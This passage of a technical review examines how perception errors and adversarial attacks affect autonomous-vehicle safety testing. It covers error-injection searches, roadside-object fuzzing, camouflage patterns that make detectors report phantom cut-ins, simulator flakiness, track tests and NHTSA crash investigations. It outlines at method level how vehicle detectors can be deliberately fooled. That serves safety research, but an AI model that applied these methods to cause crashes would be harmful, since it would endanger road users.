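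*Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) combined hidden vehicles with simulated sensors. Its driving model received a simulated lidar scan, planned a path and followed it for a tenth of a second before receiving the next scan. One or two initially hidden vehicles then drove into its path without giving way. The full model had fewer collisions than the version it was compared with. In this kind of test, a vehicle first appears as a few lidar points and then as more, and the model has to recognise it from those points before it can respond.

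## Experiments that make recognition fail

Once the crossing car is clear of the van, the ego vehicle's sensors can pick it up, but the recognition software may still miss it, misplace it by a metre or label it as something else. Some testers cause such errors deliberately by editing the list of detected objects before it reaches the planner, which requires no images. Others move objects in the street or change their appearance until real recognition software makes a mistake.

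A crash found either way could happen by accident, and the chance of that depends on how often the detector makes that error in ordinary traffic. Someone could also cause the crash deliberately. The chance of a successful attack depends on how many people try and how reliably their method works.

### Models of a detector's errors

Piazzoni and colleagues call their statistical model of recognition errors a perception error model. The version in *CoPEM* (2022) treats each road user in two steps. It first randomly determines whether the detector finds the road user, with a probability that depends on conditions such as the direction from the sensor. If so, it draws an error for each property, such as position or size, and adds it to the true value. A car 40 metres away might appear at 40.6 metres in one run and be missing in the next.

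According to *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022), models trained to stand in for lidar detectors reduced the computation needed to simulate a driving task in CARLA and missed road users in much the same way as the real detectors. The models are also simple enough to analyze mathematically. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) includes missed detections and measurement noise in its analysis of a vehicle's control system.

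A model of detection errors that treats road users one at a time leaves out some common errors. A camera-based detector may report one car twice at different distances, or misjudge a whole row of parked cars in the same way. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network that uses the whole scene and can add objects that do not exist. They fitted it to three camera-based detectors on nuScenes recordings, and it matched the detectors' precision 15 to 32 per cent more closely than the best of the simpler models.

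### A search for small errors

*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurate recognition can look and still cause a crash. It used two planners in CARLA. One computes its path by optimisation, and the other follows a set path using the Intelligent Driver Model. The detections reached the planner through a tracker, which links them over time and drops a vehicle only after one second without a detection.

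The search has three steps:

1. It deletes one vehicle from the planner's input for a whole run, and does this for each vehicle in turn. It keeps the vehicles whose absence leads to a crash.
2. It shortens the period of absence until it finds the shortest one that still causes the crash.
3. It restores some of the missing detections at random, with small errors in position and heading. It keeps a change if the recognition score rises and the crash still happens.

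The score, a standard one for nuScenes, combines the share of objects found with the accuracy of their boxes, and a perfect score is 1. Sadeghi and colleagues also used a version that penalises the longest unbroken run of missed detections, because the tracker can fill in isolated misses. The table shows the results for this version.

| Planner and task | Missed after step 2 | Missed after step 3 | Average position error (m) | Score |
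|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation, left turn | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Optimisation, overtaking | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Optimisation, right turn | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Intelligent Driver Model, following a car that overtakes | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Intelligent Driver Model, following a car at constant speed | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

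A single missed detection and an average position error of 12 centimetres were enough to disrupt the left turn. Following a car at constant speed was the simplest task and the hardest to disrupt, since the search had to remove 13 per cent of the detections.

Most of the crash-causing sequences scored higher than 99 per cent of the results from BEVFusion, a camera-and-lidar detector, on real recordings. They scored so well because the search left vehicles not involved in the crash almost perfectly detected and concentrated its errors on the moments when the ego vehicle was close to another vehicle. A real detector makes errors everywhere, which lowers its average even if none of them affects safety. The result is strong evidence that a good average score does not establish safety, but weaker evidence that good detectors are dangerous.

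Some of the sequences also pointed to a specific weakness that a developer could try to guard against. In these sequences, the search had learned to shift a vehicle's reported position a little further each time, which misled the tracker.

### Likely errors and unlikely crashes

Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues fitted an error model to BEVFusion and adjusted their driving system until 100 random draws from the model produced no crash in any task. That is a modest test, because a system that crashes in 3 per cent of draws would still pass it about one time in 20.

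The fitted model also assigns a likelihood to any sequence of errors. The likelihoods of the crash-causing sequences fell between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those for the detector's real output, so under the model these sequences were more likely than most of what the detector actually produced. But each likelihood is for one exact sequence, and the probability of a crash also depends on how many similar sequences cause one.

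Suppose the detector's position errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and the ego vehicle crashes only if the error stays within a particular 2-centimetre range near zero for ten frames. Errors in that range are the likeliest of all, but the chance of one in a single frame is only about 4 per cent. If the frames are independent, the chance of ten in a row is

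0.04¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴

or one in 100 trillion. If the error is the same in all ten frames, as it might be with a badly calibrated camera, the chance is 4 per cent.

Sadeghi and colleagues made increasingly strong random changes to the sequences to find out how large the dangerous regions are. The crashes soon disappeared, while the recognition scores stayed high for longer. The dangerous sequences are therefore isolated among many harmless ones of similar quality.

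Because each of these sequences is isolated, any one of them is unlikely to occur by chance. Their combined probability could still be high, because there may be very many of them and nobody has counted them. Sadeghi and colleagues say they cannot show whether the total is above or below a given safety threshold. Random changes also reveal little about errors that persist from frame to frame, which the calibration example suggests are the more likely cause of a crash.

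### The worst errors that a fitted model allows

Hanselmann and colleagues searched within their fitted model, a network that turns a set of random numbers into a pattern of errors. The search adjusts these numbers to bring the planned path closer to another road user, but keeps each number within one, two or three standard deviations of its typical value. The planner had learned to imitate human drivers, and the test was open loop with three-second plans. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the plan led to a collision.

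| Detector | Real detections | Typical modelled errors | Worst errors, 1 standard deviation | Worst errors, 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40 | 3.56 | 4.27 | 5.88 |
| BEVFormer | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 6.20 |
| StreamPETR | 3.40 | 3.58 | 4.77 | 6.28 |

The first two columns of results are close, which suggests that the model is a fair substitute for the detectors. The largest increase, from 3.36 to 6.20 per cent, is a relative increase of about 85 per cent. Even at the higher rate, the search found no collision in about 94 per cent of scenes.

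The successful error patterns were no larger than DETR3D's real errors, so each looks plausible on its own. It is less clear how rare they are. The limit applies to each random number separately, and the network uses 32 per object. A single number is more than two standard deviations above its typical value 2.3 per cent of the time, but five independent numbers all are only about six times in a billion. The search penalised unlikely combinations, but Hanselmann and colleagues do not report the probability of the ones it found.

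The errors mostly made the planner brake or accelerate suddenly, sometimes in stationary traffic. As with AdvSim's open-loop test, replanning in a closed loop would probably correct many of these plans before they caused a collision.

Adaptive stress testing deals with rarity more directly by rewarding a search for finding likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing, and found that reinforcement learning reached better solutions than a tree search, much more efficiently. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) searched over disturbances to lidar data caused by bad weather. In one example, relatively small disturbances made a car that was accelerating straight ahead seem to turn across the ego vehicle's path. The search looked for failures in tracking and prediction, so we can only infer that the ego vehicle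 would have braked.

### Ordinary errors at a junction

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) injected six kinds of error, which they call hallucinations, without using search. They did this while an ego vehicle crossed a junction without traffic lights, where it had to find a gap between five vehicles that had right of way and approached at up to 54 km/h. They ran 8,695 simulations without errors and 9,661 with them.

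Five kinds of error significantly raised the odds of a collision:

- a real vehicle missing from the list
- a vehicle on the list that does not exist
- a blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide
- a rotation of all positions by 5 to 25 degrees
- a delay of about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds

At 54 km/h, a crossing car travels 8.7 metres in 0.58 seconds, which can use up the whole margin of a narrow gap.

The sixth kind multiplied every vehicle's distance from the junction by the same factor, between 0 and 2. It brought the ego vehicle closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions, possibly because the control program received only positions. If it calculated speeds from them, the errors in distance and speed would cancel out when it estimated arrival times. With a factor of 1.5, a car 60 metres away at 15 m/s would appear to be 90 metres away at 22.5 m/s, and its estimated arrival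 time would still be 4 seconds. If so, even a very large position error can be harmless when it is consistent.

Nascimento and colleagues chose the sizes and frequencies of the errors rather than measuring them on a detector, and some of the errors were large. The experiment therefore indicates which kinds of error this driving program handles badly, but not how often a real car would crash.

### Vehicles placed where detectors miss them

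An advantage of changing the street instead of the planner's input is that the errors come from real recognition software. *V2XP-ASG* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) did this for shared perception, in which vehicles and roadside units exchange lidar data so that each can detect road users it could not detect alone. The search, run in CARLA, first picked the three sharing partners, including the ego vehicle, that together gave the worst detection. It then moved three vehicles by up to 2.5 metres in each direction and turned them by up to 45 degrees, without letting them overlap. The table gives detection accuracy by a standard measure, out of 100.

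| Detection method | Normal scenes | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle alone | 46.3 | 25.1 |
| Sharing finished detections | 62.6 | 32.8 |
| Sharing raw lidar data | 73.5 | 43.4 |
| Sharing processed features | 74.6 | 40.5 |

All three forms of sharing did worse in the adversarial scenes than a single vehicle did in normal ones. For the last method in the table, moving the vehicles caused most of the drop. On its own, it lowered accuracy to 44.4, while choosing the partners alone lowered it to 66.5. Random movements lowered accuracy only to 60.4, so the guided search helped.

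Scenes designed to be difficult for one sharing method were also difficult for the others. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the geometry, such as vehicles blocking the view of one another, rather than from the quirks of a particular network. Retraining on these scenes raised accuracy on new adversarial scenes from 43.9 to 56.3, and on normal scenes from 70.6 to 74.6.

Xiang and colleagues tested only recognition, on single scenes without a planner, so their results provide no evidence about crashes. The search also placed the vehicles without requiring them to drive there, and a car at 45 degrees to its lane is unusual except during a turn.

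### Bins, benches and traffic lights

A roadside object can affect driving without blocking the road. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TrashFuzz, a tool that rearranges ordinary objects such as bins, benches, trees and fire hydrants. Every arrangement has to follow real placement guidelines, including minimum distances from the road. TrashFuzz measures how close the ego vehicle came to breaking a traffic law, and keeps changing the arrangement to bring it closer.

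With TrashFuzz, Apollo 7.0 broke 15 of 24 testable traffic laws in simulation. It broke 14 with LawBreaker, an earlier tool that changes the behaviour of other vehicles and pedestrians. In most cases, Apollo hesitated or failed to proceed. It sometimes classified a bin as a pedestrian and waited for it to move, or merged two neighbouring bins into one vehicle. In the most dangerous case, the objects overloaded the traffic light recognition, and Apollo treated a red light as green.

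Apollo also broke laws without any added objects. Sun and colleagues listed 82 specific ways of breaking the laws and counted how many each search found. The average was 7 with no objects, 13.25 with one and 19.75 with seven, so roughly a third of the violations in the seven-object tests might have occurred with nothing on the pavement.

Sun and colleagues reproduced the failures at least three times and attributed them to Apollo's recognition, because the simulated camera and lidar data looked normal. But data can look normal to a person and still differ from a detector's training data. The objects were ready-made 3D models, and a detector trained on real streets might recognize real bins better.

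### A pattern that makes a vehicle seem to cut in

In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a fixed pattern on a vehicle's body. As the ego vehicle moves, its cameras see the pattern from changing angles, and its detector places the patterned vehicle further and further from its true position. Tracking and prediction then treat this shift as movement towards the ego vehicle's lane, and the planner may brake for a manoeuvre that is not happening.

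The researchers added the pattern digitally to recorded nuScenes images and tested three camera-based detectors. They counted an attack as successful if the planner braked at 3 m/s² or more within three frames. On scenes not used to design the patterns, the average success rate was 55 per cent with one set of prediction and planning software and 62 per cent with another. By the third frame, the detected position had moved by about half a metre on average.

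The paper's headline figure of 87.5 per cent comes from a category with only eight scenes, and the researchers tested the pattern on the same scenes they used to design it. All the scenes had also passed a filter for suitable positions and viewing angles. Some of the braking may have had other causes, since a weakened pattern that moved the vehicle by only 12 centimetres still counted as successful in 16 to 23 per cent of cases.

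Patterns rarely carried over from one detector to another. The largest shift on an unfamiliar detector was 13 centimetres, compared with 43 to 68 centimetres on the detector the pattern was designed for. An attacker would therefore need access to the target's detector or a close copy of it. Nobody has yet shown that the pattern works on a painted vehicle in changing light. In these experiments, the planner's braking also did not affect later images.

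### Attack and accident

A camouflage pattern of this kind will not appear by chance, so estimates of how often detectors make errors in ordinary traffic cannot be used to estimate its risk. Suppose a certain recognition error causes a crash and occurs by chance in one of every billion approaches to a junction. A fleet that makes a million approaches a day would have one such crash about every three years. If somebody can produce the same error deliberately and the method works one time in five, ten attempts would cause two crashes on average, however rarely the error occurs by chance.

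The sequences that Sadeghi and colleagues found stopped working after small changes, and on a real street the light, speed and angle vary from one car to the next. An attacker would therefore find it hard to cause an error that depends on exact timing, but could keep trying.

The roadside objects in TrashFuzz could cause a failure by accident or in a deliberate attack. The risk of an accident depends on how many streets already have an arrangement that causes the failure, and the risk of an attack depends on how many people would move a bin to create one. Sun and colleagues describe their method as an attack, but accidents may be the greater concern because the objects are common and lawfully placed.

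Edits to a planner's inputs are best understood as errors that could happen by accident, because an attacker at the roadside can't change the list of objects directly. The attacker would need a physical method that produces the right errors at the right time.

### Whether an error changes the driving

The Pylot experiments showed that most recognition errors do not make the whole system fail, and the same is true of many errors caused deliberately. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) examined attacks on camera-based detection and found that losses of precision and driving safety did not always occur together.

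*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) studied attacks that make a detector miss objects such as stop signs and pedestrians. It identified limitations that kept earlier attacks from having much effect on a complete driving system. A new attack design that took the rest of the system into account raised the rate of rule violations by around 70 per cent. A detector's failure rate under attack can therefore overstate or understate the attack's danger.

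*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end models, TransFuser and InterFuser, in a closed loop in CARLA. Both models use lidar as well as cameras, but the attacks affected only the camera images. One attack blurred the images, another added coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference, and a third added faint patterns that detectors mistake for objects. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation.

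| Attack | Frames affected | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74 |
| Blur | All | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Strong interference | All | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference | Every 4th | 100 | 13 |
| Strong interference | Every 11th | 22 | 100 |

Constant blur clearly disabled both models. The results for interference are harder to interpret, since TransFuser drove perfectly when it affected every fourth frame and badly when it affected every eleventh. InterFuser scored higher under some attacks than with no attack. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the interference stripes cover an important part of the image.

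Chance is another likely explanation. All the tests used one route of 1,130 metres, and each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6. The results include scores of 60, 36 and 21.6, which are exactly what one, two and three such collisions would give on a completed route. This suggests that each score comes from a single run, in which one unlucky encounter can lower the score from 100 to 60. A low score also doesn't always mean a crash. Under constant strong interference, TransFuser covered about 3 metres of the route and had no recorded violations.

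For a modular system, a tester can ask in advance which errors would matter. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, insert an imaginary object at one location after another and check whether the planner's action changes. Their main planner has three actions: keep going, slow down or brake hard. It chooses among them according to the deceleration needed to stop before any object within 1.2 metres of the centre of its path and up to 80 metres ahead. The threshold for hard braking is 3.5 m/s². At 15 m/s, ignoring reaction time, stopping takes that much deceleration at a distance of

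15² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 32 metres

If the ego vehicle is already slowing for a stationary car 60 metres ahead, failing to detect a second stationary car changes its action only if the second car is within 32 metres. If the ego vehicle is already braking hard, failing to detect an object cannot change its action, although a false detection may be causing the braking.

Pham Cong and colleagues use this map to save computation. A detector first runs on a low-resolution image, then re-examines at higher resolution only the places where an unseen object would matter and the detections on which the current action depends. With about a quarter of the pixels, this method led the planner to the same action as full high-resolution detection in 97.5 to 98.7 per cent of frames on three sets of recordings. Low-resolution detection alone led to the same action in 91 to 97 per cent of frames, provided it used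 the same method of estimating distance. Most of the errors added by low resolution therefore did not change this planner's action, partly because most frames required no braking.

An adversarial search could use the same map to find where a missed detection would do the most damage. Sadeghi and colleagues' first step is similar, but it can only delete vehicles that are already in the scene. However, the map is only as good as the planner. In the van scene, the car in the side street is outside the planner's narrow corridor until it pulls out. An imaginary car there would not change the planner's action, so the method would not check that spot, even though a more cautious planner would slow down for a car there.

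In a closed-loop test, Pham Cong and colleagues ran the braking planner on 155 CARLA routes, three times each. Preventable collisions occurred in 1.5 per cent of runs with low-resolution detection, 1.1 per cent with full high-resolution detection and 0.4 per cent with their method. That is about seven, five and two of the 465 runs, too few to rank the three reliably. The planner braked hard unnecessarily 4.25, 3.97 and 3.07 times per run, respectively, which is a clearer difference.

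## Track tests and road crashes

The crashes described so far happened in simulators or on altered recordings, and a real car might not repeat them. Researchers can check this on a test track, where a dummy replaces the pedestrian or the other vehicle. The car's sensors work in real light on a real road, so a missed detection can't be a rendering error. But track tests are slow, and the few published ones contain very few runs.

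### Simulated failures repeated on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested one encounter in a simulator and then on a test track in California. The ego vehicle turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. The tests differ only in how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they pause. The researchers drew 1,294 combinations of these three values at random and ran them in LGSVL, a 3D simulator, on a digital copy of the track. Apollo drove the car and used its own recognition both in the simulator and on the track.

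A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so an unsafe run was a very close call if the pedestrian was in front of the car, but less close if they were beside it. About 2 per cent of the simulated runs were unsafe.

Fremont and colleagues chose seven of the simulated cases and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy on a moving platform. The table gives the smallest distance between the two centres.

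| Result in simulation | Distance in simulation (m) | Distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginally safe | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginally safe | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginally safe | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Clearly safe | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
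| Clearly safe | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Only one of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation was unsafe. If the simulator's results were unrelated to the track results, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, assuming that the runs were independent. The simulation therefore helped to find dangerous encounters.

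The agreement rate of five in eight is much less certain. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent. Repeated track runs of the same unsafe case also varied, with only 5 of the 12 possible pairs of runs giving the same result. This was partly because an operator started the pedestrian dummy by hand when a timer ran out, so it did not set off at exactly the same moment each time.

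Even if most simulated failures also occurred on the track, the simulator could still miss many real failures. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. If five in eight of those were unsafe on the track, that would be about 16 real failures. If 2 per cent of the other 1,268 were also unsafe on the track, that would add about 25, and the simulator would have missed most of the real failures. Five runs of clearly safe cases are far too few to rule this out.

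To measure the gap more directly, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using the timings recorded on the track. After they aligned the paths in time, the real path differed from the simulated ones by an average of 0.9 to 1.4 metres, while the simulated paths differed from each other by an average of 0.2 to 0.4 metres. A difference of a metre can easily change the result, since one of the unsafe cases had broken the 2.5-metre limit by only 27 centimetres. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope.

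The researchers then replayed the data from the six unsafe track runs to look for causes. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first, which is a planning fault. The researchers don't report what caused the simulated failures, so a case that was unsafe both in the simulator and on the track may have had a different cause in each.

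Setting up the encounter took about eight people half a day, and around 25 runs took another half-day. At that pace, running each of the 520 hazardous behaviours that SafePlanner found in Apollo once would take about 10 working days, even with no further setup.

### Repeating a simulation unchanged

A simulator can give different results for the same test, so some of its disagreement with a track would remain even if it copied the track perfectly. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran each of 128 CARLA scenarios ten times with TransFuser++, a later version of the end-to-end model TransFuser. They controlled the driving system's own randomness, but the number of crashes or other violations still varied between runs in 40 scenarios (31 per cent).

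In one of these, the ego vehicle met a red car at a four-way stop. It passed safely in one run and hit the car in another. In a third run, the two vehicles blocked each other, and in a fourth the ego vehicle tried to push through and hit both the car and a motorcyclist. Tiny differences in position at the start of the encounter probably led to different decisions. The scenario that varied most did so because of a software bug. The ego vehicle drove straight through a street barrier every time, and CARLA counted anything from zero to five collisions.

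The 31 per cent therefore includes scenarios where only the count changed, for example from one collision to two. Collisions with other vehicles varied more than any other violation, which is a problem for adversarial tests because they usually count these collisions.

The same researchers found no variation in 200 MetaDrive scenarios. Those scenarios used a different driving program and simpler traffic, but every vehicle's recorded movements were also identical from run to run, so the simulator itself was repeatable. CARLA depends on a game engine, which may be designed more for fast graphics than for repeatability. It also runs many calculations at once, and their order can affect the result.

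In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) counted only changes between pass and fail. Across five combinations of simulator and driving system, the result changed between runs in 1 to 74 per cent of tests, depending on the combination and the safety rule. In one CARLA test, Pylot avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another, and both runs looked realistic. In another test, a simpler driving program completed one run normally but later left the road, crossed a car park and hit a building in a repeat run. Pylot's results changed less often than TransFuser's, and the set-up that tested only lane keeping had the fewest changes.

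An adversarial search makes the problem worse because it keeps the runs that failed. Suppose it runs 1,000 scenarios once each, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a crash. It would record about 50 crashes, but if the tester ran those 50 scenarios again, only two or three would end in a crash. The tester might conclude that the first crashes were simulator errors, or that a software update had fixed them. Even if the tester ran such a scenario ten times, as Osikowicz and colleagues recommend, there would be no crash about 60 per cent of the time.

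Real traffic varies, so a crash that occurs only in some runs can still come from a real fault. The bicycle crash is therefore worth investigating, whereas the drive through the barrier mainly exposed a fault in the simulator. Testers could run each scenario repeatedly and report how often it fails. Researchers could then compare track results with that failure rate instead of with a single simulated run.

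### The same test in two simulators

Running a test in a second simulator can show whether a failure depends on the first simulator's software. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping systems that steer from camera images in several simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others. On average, 47 per cent of the failures found with a single simulator also occurred in the others. When the search for failures ran every test in two simulators and favoured roads on which both agreed, the share rose to 70 per cent.

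These tests had no other traffic, so the percentages may not apply to adversarial vehicles. Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than agreement between a simulator and a track test, because both simulators could draw road markings too clearly and miss the same failure. A failure that appears in only one simulator could also be real, if that simulator is the more accurate one.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the paired experiment that would show what recognition adds to an adversarial test. It tested Autoware Mini, a smaller version of Autoware, in two simulators. Autoware Mini had to detect road users from simulated lidar data in CARLA, but received their true positions in its own simple simulator. In one scenario a pedestrian crossed in front of the ego vehicle, and in another a slower vehicle cut in. The search varied speeds, distances and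 the length of the cut-in.

When the two simulators disagree, a true-position test either produces a crash that doesn't occur in CARLA, which wastes the search's time, or misses one that does. Sorokin and colleagues consider the missed crash more serious. They ran a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trained a program to predict from a scenario's settings whether the results would agree. The search then used the simple simulator where the program predicted agreement and CARLA everywhere else.

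In three case studies, including one with a different planner and different simulators, this method found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the more detailed simulator as a search that used only that simulator, and it needed 31 per cent fewer of the slower runs. Choosing between the simulators at random did not give the same benefit, so their disagreements must depend partly on settings such as speed and distance, in a pattern the program can learn.

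However, the experiment doesn't show whether recognition caused the disagreements. CARLA also models the car's movement in more detail than the simple simulator, so a crash that appears only in CARLA might come from late detection or from longer braking. Feeding true positions to Autoware Mini inside CARLA would separate these two causes.

### Dummies and virtual vehicles on a real track

Liu and colleagues, who estimated Autoware's crash rate in simulation, also tested two real cars at the University of Michigan's Mcity track. One was a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance system. A dummy car turned left across its path in five tests, and a dummy child crossed the road away from a crosswalk in another five. The dummies stood on robotic platforms low enough for a car to drive over. The Tesla used only its own sensors, so these tests included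 recognition.

The Tesla passed all ten tests. A system that fails one such test in four would still pass ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time, so this is modest evidence. The car was also travelling at only about 20 miles per hour. In simulation, Autoware collided in 56 per cent of the cases with a left-turning vehicle and 79 per cent of those with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, even though it had true positions. But the Tesla results don't show whether those simulated failures would occur on a track, because the researchers tested different driving systems in simulation and on the track.

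The other car, a Lincoln running Autoware, drove on the empty track among virtual vehicles. A simulator received the real car's position, moved the virtual traffic in response and sent the traffic's positions back to the car. This is safer than using real vehicles and lets testers surround the car with traffic. A 2023 study in *Nature* by Feng and colleagues had already used this approach with Autoware on motorway and urban tracks. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the researchers trained the virtual vehicles only on safety-critical data, so the test car met rare events sooner.

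In one of the new tests, a virtual car ran a red light. Autoware, which had a green light, slowed down, but not enough to avoid the collision. It had shown a similar weakness in simulation, where it often did not yield to an aggressive vehicle until that vehicle was in its path. Liu and colleagues report a variety of crashes over several laps and describe them as consistent with the simulation, but they give no counts, so their results can't be compared with the agreement rate from California.

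The researchers bypassed Autoware's recognition on the track, as they had in simulation, and the virtual traffic came from the same model, so similar crashes are unsurprising. The track tests added a physical car, with real steering, brakes and delays. The same equipment can draw virtual vehicles into the car's camera images and pass those images to the driving system. This would include recognition in the test but reintroduce the risk of rendering errors, which the dummies avoid.

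### A standard for virtual test environments

Regulators must now judge evidence from simulators as well as tracks. Two recent United Nations agreements, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that each test environment is credible, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*.

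In October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, a method for assessing whether a virtual test environment is trustworthy. It covers the environment's performance, its development process and how testers use it. The assessment can support an application under Regulation No. 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

The specification applies to both open-loop and closed-loop testing. It does not cover the validation of individual simulation models, such as sensor models and vehicle dynamics models (ISO, 2026). A manufacturer relying on a sensor-based test will therefore need separate evidence that its simulated lidar or camera data are good enough. The specification also does not assess the driving system itself, so qualifying a simulator does not show that the cars tested in it are safe.

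### A child behind a parked SUV

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi with no safety operator on board hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off. According to Waymo, the child suffered minor injuries. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation five days later. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the circumstances and lists the questions for investigators, but gives no findings.

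Waymo said that its system detected the child and slowed the car, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The company also said that the car performed as planned, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). If so, the main question is whether the plan was cautious enough. NHTSA is examining whether the car drove cautiously enough, given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave in such places.

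NHTSA does not give the car's speed or the distance at which the child came into view, but a made-up example shows why the approach speed matters. Suppose a child appears 8 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second, as in the earlier braking example. At 8 m/s (29 km/h), the delay uses up 4 metres and the car hits the child at

√(8² − 2 × 6 × 4) = 4 m/s

or about 14 km/h. At 7 m/s (25 km/h), it stops about 40 centimetres short. In both cases, recognition works as soon as the child is visible and the braking is the same. OnCue would label the faster case Anticipatory if swerving was also impossible, because only an earlier response would have prevented the collision. A true-position test would not expose this problem.

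### Vehicles lost in glare and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla began in October 2024 with four crashes of cars using Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, such as glare or airborne dust. It concerns road users in the car's path that the system failed to detect or lost track of. The system relies only on cameras, and it is supposed to detect when their view is too poor and warn the driver, who must supervise it at all times.

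By March 2026, the investigation had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

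Tesla has since worked on an update to the system that detects poor visibility. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage, an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026. It now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

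These crashes are strong evidence that recognition failures of this kind happen on real roads. They also show the limits of the ten tests at Mcity, which assessed driving in daytime and in sunny or cloudy weather. Detecting a dummy car in good light does not show that the cameras would detect the same car through dust.

### What crash records leave out

Neither investigation can show what share of crashes recognition problems cause. NHTSA selected the Tesla crashes because visibility was poor, so recognition problems were likely to be common among them. Its summary omits the speeds and the distances at which the system lost track of the vehicles ahead. Without these, an outsider can't work out whether a better planner, such as one that slowed down in glare, could have avoided the crashes.

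The number of crashes is also uncertain. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. Tesla did not report the fatal crash of November 2023 until June 2024. Even a complete count would not give a crash rate unless Tesla also disclosed how far its cars had driven in similar conditions. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA, citing a Reuters investigation and criticising both Tesla's safety statistics and the gaps in NHTSA's data collection.

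Crash reports also omit near misses, which can distort the apparent causes of failures. Of the six unsafe runs on the California track, only one ended in a collision, caused by a recognition failure. If all six had happened on a public road, crash reports would probably have included only that collision. Anyone relying on those reports would have blamed recognition alone, although planning was the likely cause of four of the six failures.

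Records of human crashes give some idea of how much blocked views matter. Kahn and colleagues cite a US survey in which 7.8 per cent of collisions at junctions happened because a driver wrongly decided to turn with an obstructed view. The figure leaves out other blocked views, such as a child running out in front of a car going straight. It also may not apply to self-driving cars, whose sensors are in different places from a driver's eyes and whose planners may be more or less cautious than a human driver.

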